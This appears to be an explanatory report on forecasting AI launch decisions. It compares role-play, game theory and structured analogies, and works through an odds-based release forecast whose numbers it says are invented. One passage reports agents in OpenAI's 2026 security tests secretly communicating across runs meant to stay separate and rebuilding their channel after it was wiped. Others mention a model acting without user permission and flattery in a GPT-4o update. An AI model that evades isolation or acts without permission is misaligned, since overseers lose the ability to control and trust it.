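The numbers are invented, but American officials did intervene over GPT-5.6 and Fable in 2026. Past launches can mislead a forecaster who is trying to predict such interventions. A company that has seen officials take a rival's model offline may consult them before setting a launch date. Announced launches would then look less likely to face intervention than before, because companies would not have set dates for the ones officials opposed.

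After reports that a developer is briefing officials or that a government agency is testing an unreleased model, a forecaster should estimate the two probabilities separately. Written rules make this easier. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount. When officials approve customers one by one, as with GPT-5.6, outsiders have to guess what officials will accept. Until outsiders know, the possibility of an order mostly makes the forecast less certain. Once a government has set a clear limit that the model exceeds, the forecaster should expect a delay even under strong competitive pressure.

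Negotiated limits can take effect suddenly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should begin only when a set number of laboratories have signed, as with many treaties. If at least four of five laboratories have to sign and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance of success is 74%, compared with 33% for the earlier example of a pause that needed all five. The laboratories' behaviour would change little until the fourth signature and a great deal after it, so tracking signatures would be a better way to predict the change than watching behaviour. Even a successful agreement would not bind developers that hadn't signed.

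### When AI systems make the choices

The regularities about pressure describe people, who worry about losing customers, get tired and copy their rivals. AI agents now make some of the same choices. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against explaining an AI system's actions by human motives such as ambition or fear. They argue that it is more useful to find out what objective the system is pursuing, what actions are open to it and whether people can intervene. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of extreme risks, but the advice also applies to an agent that buys software.

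Suppose a bank tells an agent to use the cheapest model that passes its tests. Human managers might take months to change supplier, but the agent could move all the bank's work overnight after a price cut. The manager who wrote the instruction may have wanted to save money without upsetting customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person has moved on. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating the figure as rough.

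Agents could also make large groups harder to predict. Many companies may use agents built on the same model, with similar instructions, which would make their decisions correlated. In the earlier example of 10,000 users who might cancel, a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions would raise the standard deviation of the share who leave from 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Forecasting a crowd would then lose most of its usual advantage over forecasting one firm.

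AI that speeds up research can let developers build models faster than reviewers can assess them. If a developer builds a new generation every month and a single review team needs two months for each review, the team will have reviewed only three of the six generations built after six months. The developer then has to wait, hire more reviewers or launch with less evidence. Forecasters can't tell which it will choose from past launches that had complete reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the backlog "review debt", and a growing backlog is a good reason to widen a launch forecast.

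Experience with people can also mislead forecasters about how agents respond to being stopped. During OpenAI's security tests in 2026, agents used a message board to communicate between runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI wiped the board, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Most employees would be more careful after a warning like that. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, so a forecaster outside the company could not have used this evidence.

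People still approve the launches of the leading models, so evidence about executives remains relevant to those decisions. A forecaster with access to an AI agent can also put the same system in the same situation a thousand times, which is impossible with a chief executive. But the results depend heavily on the instructions, as the race experiments with language models showed, and the next version may behave differently. A forecaster predicting whether the bank will change supplier therefore needs to know which model its agent runs on, what instruction it was given and whether a person has to approve the switch.

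## Which methods predict such decisions best, and how is a forecast built?

A forecaster can ask an expert, consult a game theorist, look for similar past cases, stage a role-play or look up a market price. Researchers have compared several of these methods on real disputes whose outcomes they already knew. Role-playing did best, predicting about twice as many decisions correctly as experts' unaided judgement. None of the disputes was about launching an AI model, so the results are more useful for choosing a method than for estimating how accurate a forecast of a launch will be.

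### Role-players and game theorists

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the new companies' managers to predict how those companies would behave. The role-players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that Contact ignored the exercise. It then tried game theory, which didn't help, and found out "to our cost" that the role-play had been right.

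Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and tests whether it was a fluke. The test used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a steel company's investment decision and a sit-in by artists who wanted government support. Everyone received the same description of a conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions. One group, mostly students, picked the most likely decision. A second group of 21 game theorists did the same, spending about 40 minutes on each conflict. In the third group, also mostly students, each person received a role, met the others in character and negotiated, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. The decision they reached was the forecast.

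On average, the role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Random guessing would have scored 27%.

Critics suggested that the original six conflicts might not have suited game theory. In response, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had analysed themselves: an employee's grievance over pay, a telecoms takeover and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over water. Across these three and five of the original six, game theorists got 31% right, the same as unaided students, and role-plays got 62%. The role-plays did better in all eight conflicts. If each method had been equally likely to do better in each conflict, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 256.

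A single role-play can still be wrong. Only 29% of the role-plays predicted how the artists' sit-in would end, and 40% got the takeover right. But the most common decision across a conflict's role-plays was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct for three. It is therefore better to run about ten role-plays with different people. Green estimates that this takes the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, with 40 hours for writing the description and ten for ten role-plays with six students each.

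The studies tested game theorists more than game theory, since nobody had to build a model. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted made forecasts. Students who rated the game theorists' explanations gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. The forecasts that seemed to apply it more were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A carefully built model, like those of Choi or Fudenberg and their co-authors, might do better than a game theorist's quick opinion.

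The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the first study's design had, if anything, favoured game theory. Armstrong also excluded one of the original six conflicts, about a drug called Panalba, because the opposing sides never interacted in it. The role-players all played board members of the company that made the drug, and no one represented the people taking it. In this conflict, the game theorists were right 84% of the time, the role-players 76%, and unaided judges 34%.

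This excluded case may be the most relevant to AI launches. Executives deciding whether to launch a faulty model are also colleagues in a meeting, and most of the people the fault could harm are absent. One case isn't conclusive, but it suggests that when a company decides alone, working out its incentives can be as useful as role-playing. Role-playing should have a bigger advantage when the outcome depends on bargaining, as it did when American officials and OpenAI settled who could use GPT-5.6.

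### Imagining a role and recalling similar cases

As an easier substitute for role-playing, forecasters often ask themselves what they would do in the other person's place. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested this on nine conflicts. Students who imagined the parties' points of view were right 33% of the time, and postgraduates at a naval college, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have scored 28%, and groups who acted out the roles scored 60%. A likely reason for the gap is that someone thinking alone has to invent each side's reply to the other, while in a role-play another person supplies it. An analyst who asks "What would I do if I ran Anthropic?" should therefore give the answer little weight.

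Similar past cases help more, if people use them systematically. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced member about comparable teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The man had known about the other teams when he made his first guess but hadn't used that knowledge.

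Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this story and propose a procedure for avoiding the mistake. An administrator writes a short description of the case and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates their similarity to the new case from 0 to 10, and notes which possible outcome each one suggests for the new case. The administrator then uses the outcome suggested by the case each expert rated most similar as that expert's forecast.

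In eight conflicts, this procedure was right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. The last step matters because experts' final predictions sometimes contradict the analogies they listed. In the 22 cases where this happened, the experts' predictions were right 25% of the time, while the administrator's rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Experts who could think of at least two analogous situations, and had direct experience of the closest one, made forecasts that were 60% accurate. That is nearly as good as role-playing, but the figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Years of experience in managing conflicts didn't improve accuracy, so someone who took part in two similar launches may be a better source than a veteran who has only read about them.

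The main results so far are:

| Method | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | – |
| Students' unaided judgement | 31% | 354 |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Game theorists | 31% | 101 |
| Imagining the roles | 31–33% | 208 |
| Structured analogies | 46% | 97 |
| Role-playing | 62% | 105 |

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts concern the same eight or nine conflicts. Nearly all of it also comes from Green and Armstrong, who have long recommended role-playing. Green acknowledges that most of the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts had ended, whereas a real forecaster has to write the list beforehand.

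Litsiou and three colleagues later tested a looser version of the analogy method in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They asked 55 people with some relevant knowledge to predict whether a disguised space mission would meet its goals. Using analogies improved on unaided judgement, and pooling the analogies in group discussions improved the forecasts further, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. A single space mission can't resolve that disagreement, but the results suggest that analogies are useful outside negotiations.

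Forecasters should also be careful about trusting the most confident expert. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts' high-confidence predictions about conflicts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%. Asking people to think in frequencies doesn't seem to help either, since imagining similar cases gives them no new information about how real ones turned out. In the research that *Elusive Conflict Experts* quotes, novices who imagined 100 similar situations were no more accurate.

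### Exercises about an AI race

Several groups run role-plays about AI. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe it as a way to explore possible futures and learn from the experience, and they draw their lessons from the people who ran the games. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of a National Security Council committee who discuss a crisis involving advanced AI and recommend a response to the president.

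These exercises resemble Green's role-plays, but their designers use them mainly to train people and to find problems nobody had considered. Testing them as forecasts would require comparing the players' decisions with what real governments and companies later did in the same situation, which is difficult when the situation is an imagined crisis that may never happen. The designers also choose the crisis, so even a perfectly realistic exercise would only show how people respond to that crisis, and the forecaster would still have to estimate how likely it is. In a long game, the person running it has to decide quickly whether a player's unusual plan succeeds, and those rulings can affect the result as much as the players do.

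A release decision is much easier to test. Suppose a developer has announced a model and a rival has just launched one. Researchers could recruit ten groups to play the developer's chief executive, safety lead, head of sales and board, give them 90 minutes and record whether each group launches, limits access or delays. Within a few months they could compare the groups' decisions with the developer's. After 20 or 30 launches, they would know whether the method works for AI companies. The main difficulty is writing the briefing, since outsiders often don't know the test results or contracts that the real executives can see.

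Researchers could run such an exercise thousands of times with language models in place of people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had models play leaders in nuclear crises, calls this a potentially powerful tool if researchers can establish where the models do and don't reason like people. It also found systematic differences between models. Language models reproduced human players' choices poorly in the race experiment described earlier, so running many simulated board meetings can't replace running a few with people.

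### Markets and forecasting records

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so the price roughly shows how likely traders think the event is. Some of these contracts are on AI launches, and their prices are convenient because they combine many people's information and change within minutes of a leak.

To judge a market's record on launches, a forecaster should look at prices on the day the forecast was needed. If a contract costs 50 cents two months before a launch and 95 cents the day before, the first price has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.0025. Averaging over the whole period makes the market look good at predicting launches early, even though the second price may reflect only a leaked launch date. Traders with inside knowledge can make a price more accurate, but only after the company has made a decision.

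*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a forum post that reviews the research, found few studies that compared skilled generalist forecasters with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. For predicting an AI launch, this evidence gives little reason to prefer a good forecaster who knows nothing about the company to a well-informed specialist, or the reverse.

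Other forecasts cover AI progress in general. The AI Digest surveyed people on their predictions for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those predictions with what happened.

Someone who was right about AI progress may be wrong about releases, because progress builds up over months, while a few people can reverse a release decision overnight. But the pace of progress can still affect a release forecast. If AI improves faster than forecasters expect, models will be ready to launch sooner, and a base rate from 2024 may be too low for 2026. Faster progress could also produce more alarming test results, which would lower the estimate.

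### A release forecast, step by step

Suppose a developer is testing a new model when a rival launches one. The developer has fallen behind, and its review has found a fault that staff have not yet fixed: its new model sometimes acts without asking the user's permission. Will the developer release the model within 60 days of the rival's launch?

The forecaster first has to decide what counts as a yes. Here, the answer is yes if any paying customer can use the model by day 60, whether or not staff have fixed the fault by then. A successor with a new name doesn't count. This exclusion can decide the result, as it would have for a forecast about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld and replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra.

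Next comes a base rate. Imagine that the forecaster has records of 100 past occasions on which a developer was testing a model when a rival launched one:

| | Released within 60 days | Not released within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 80 | 20 |
| The developer was behind | 36 (45%) | 5 (25%) |
| Its review had found an unresolved fault | 12 (15%) | 12 (60%) |

The base rate is 80%. Adjusting it is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4.

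We then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Being behind was 1.8 times as common before releases as when no release followed (45%/25%), so the odds rise to 7.2. An unresolved fault was a quarter as common before releases (15%/60%), so the odds fall to 1.8. To convert the odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus the odds, which gives a forecast of 1.8/2.8, or 64%.

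The fault has lowered the forecast considerably, but a release is still more likely than not. In this invented world, developers released 12 of the 24 models with unresolved faults, so assuming that a failed review always stops a launch would be wrong about half the time.

### How much each input matters

Real forecasters don't have 100 comparable occasions. Even if they did, only about eight of them would involve both a developer that was behind and an unresolved fault. The three inputs are therefore partly guesses, and the forecaster should find out how much the answer depends on each one:

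| Input | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (80%) | 70% | 51% | 90% | 80% |
| Multiplier for being behind (1.8) | 1 | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| Multiplier for the fault (0.25) | 0.1 | 42% | 0.5 | 78% |
| All three together | | 19% | | 93% |

Over these ranges, the fault affects the forecast most, so a forecaster with limited time should first find out how serious it is. The multiplier might be 0.1 for a fault that the company's safety framework treats as a reason not to launch, and 0.5 for one that only a few testers noticed, like the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

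The 1.8 multiplier for being behind is probably too high, since there was only weak evidence for such an effect in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. If the forecaster doesn't believe that being behind makes a difference, the multiplier should be 1, which lowers the forecast to 50%.

The last row of the table shows the danger of false precision. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but a forecaster who publishes "64%" should also publish the inputs, so that readers who disagree with one can calculate their own forecast.

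### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds is correct only if each new piece of evidence adds information that the rest doesn't provide. If the forecaster also learns that the developer is losing customers and that its investors are impatient, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each, the odds rise from 1.8 to about 4 and the forecast from 64% to 80%. But if customers are leaving and investors are impatient because the developer is behind, the forecaster has counted the same fact three times.

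To avoid this, the forecaster should look only at past occasions when the developer was behind and check whether losing customers was more common before releases than before delays. If it was equally common before both, the right multiplier is 1. Similarly, five articles about a failed review count as one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same leaked memo.

A base rate can already include the effect of a later adjustment, which is easy to miss. If the forecaster had taken the 80% only from occasions when a rival launched a *stronger* model, the developer would have been behind every time, and multiplying by 1.8 would count the effect of being behind twice. Without that multiplier, the forecast is 50%.

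The effect of one piece of evidence can also depend on another. A company that is losing customers may overrule a failed review that it would take seriously if it had a comfortable lead. If a fault halves the odds of a release when the developer is behind, instead of cutting them to a quarter, the forecast rises to 78%. To detect such an effect, a forecaster would have to compare trailing developers that had a fault with trailing developers that had none, and there may be only a handful of each.

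### Checking the number against other methods

A forecaster can check the arithmetic against role-plays and analogies. Suppose ten groups act out the developer's meeting and seven decide to launch. Suppose also that five experts list similar cases, and for two of them the closest case ended in a release. For example, an expert who remembered GPT-6.1 Astra would predict no release, while one who thought the GPT-4o update more similar would predict a release.

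The three methods then give 64%, 70% and 40%. The forecaster shouldn't multiply the role-play odds by a further factor, because the players already took the rival and the fault into account when they decided. A simple average, 58%, is a reasonable compromise. The forecaster should also look into why the methods disagree. If the experts knew of a promise to customers or regulators that the briefing left out, their lower figure deserves more weight.

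The forecast should also fall as days pass without a release, even if there is no other news. Suppose that a release, if it comes within the 60 days, is equally likely on each day. After 30 days without one, half of the original 64% is ruled out, which leaves 32% for a release against the original 36% for no release. The new forecast is 32/(32 + 36), or 47%. If most launches come soon after a rival's, the forecast should fall faster.

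### Grading the forecast

If the developer releases the model by day 60, the 64% forecast has a Brier score of (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64², or 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. That doesn't prove the method was bad, because even if 64% was the right probability, the developer would miss the date 36% of the time. The forecaster should add the case to the record and revise the inputs only modestly, since this is one exception. If the company saw the forecast before deciding, the forecaster should record that too, because the forecast may have influenced the decision.

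Even when 64% is exactly right, a 64% forecast scores 0.23 on average, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Someone who ignored the fault and said 80% would also average about 0.25, so in this example leaving out the review removes that small advantage.

These differences are so small that the expected advantage over 50% would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 180 independent forecasts of this kind. At a dozen launches a year, that would take 15 years. Checking the inputs separately is quicker. The base rate applies to every launch by a rival, whether or not a review has found a fault, so a forecaster who follows several developers could discover within a year or two that 80% is far too high.
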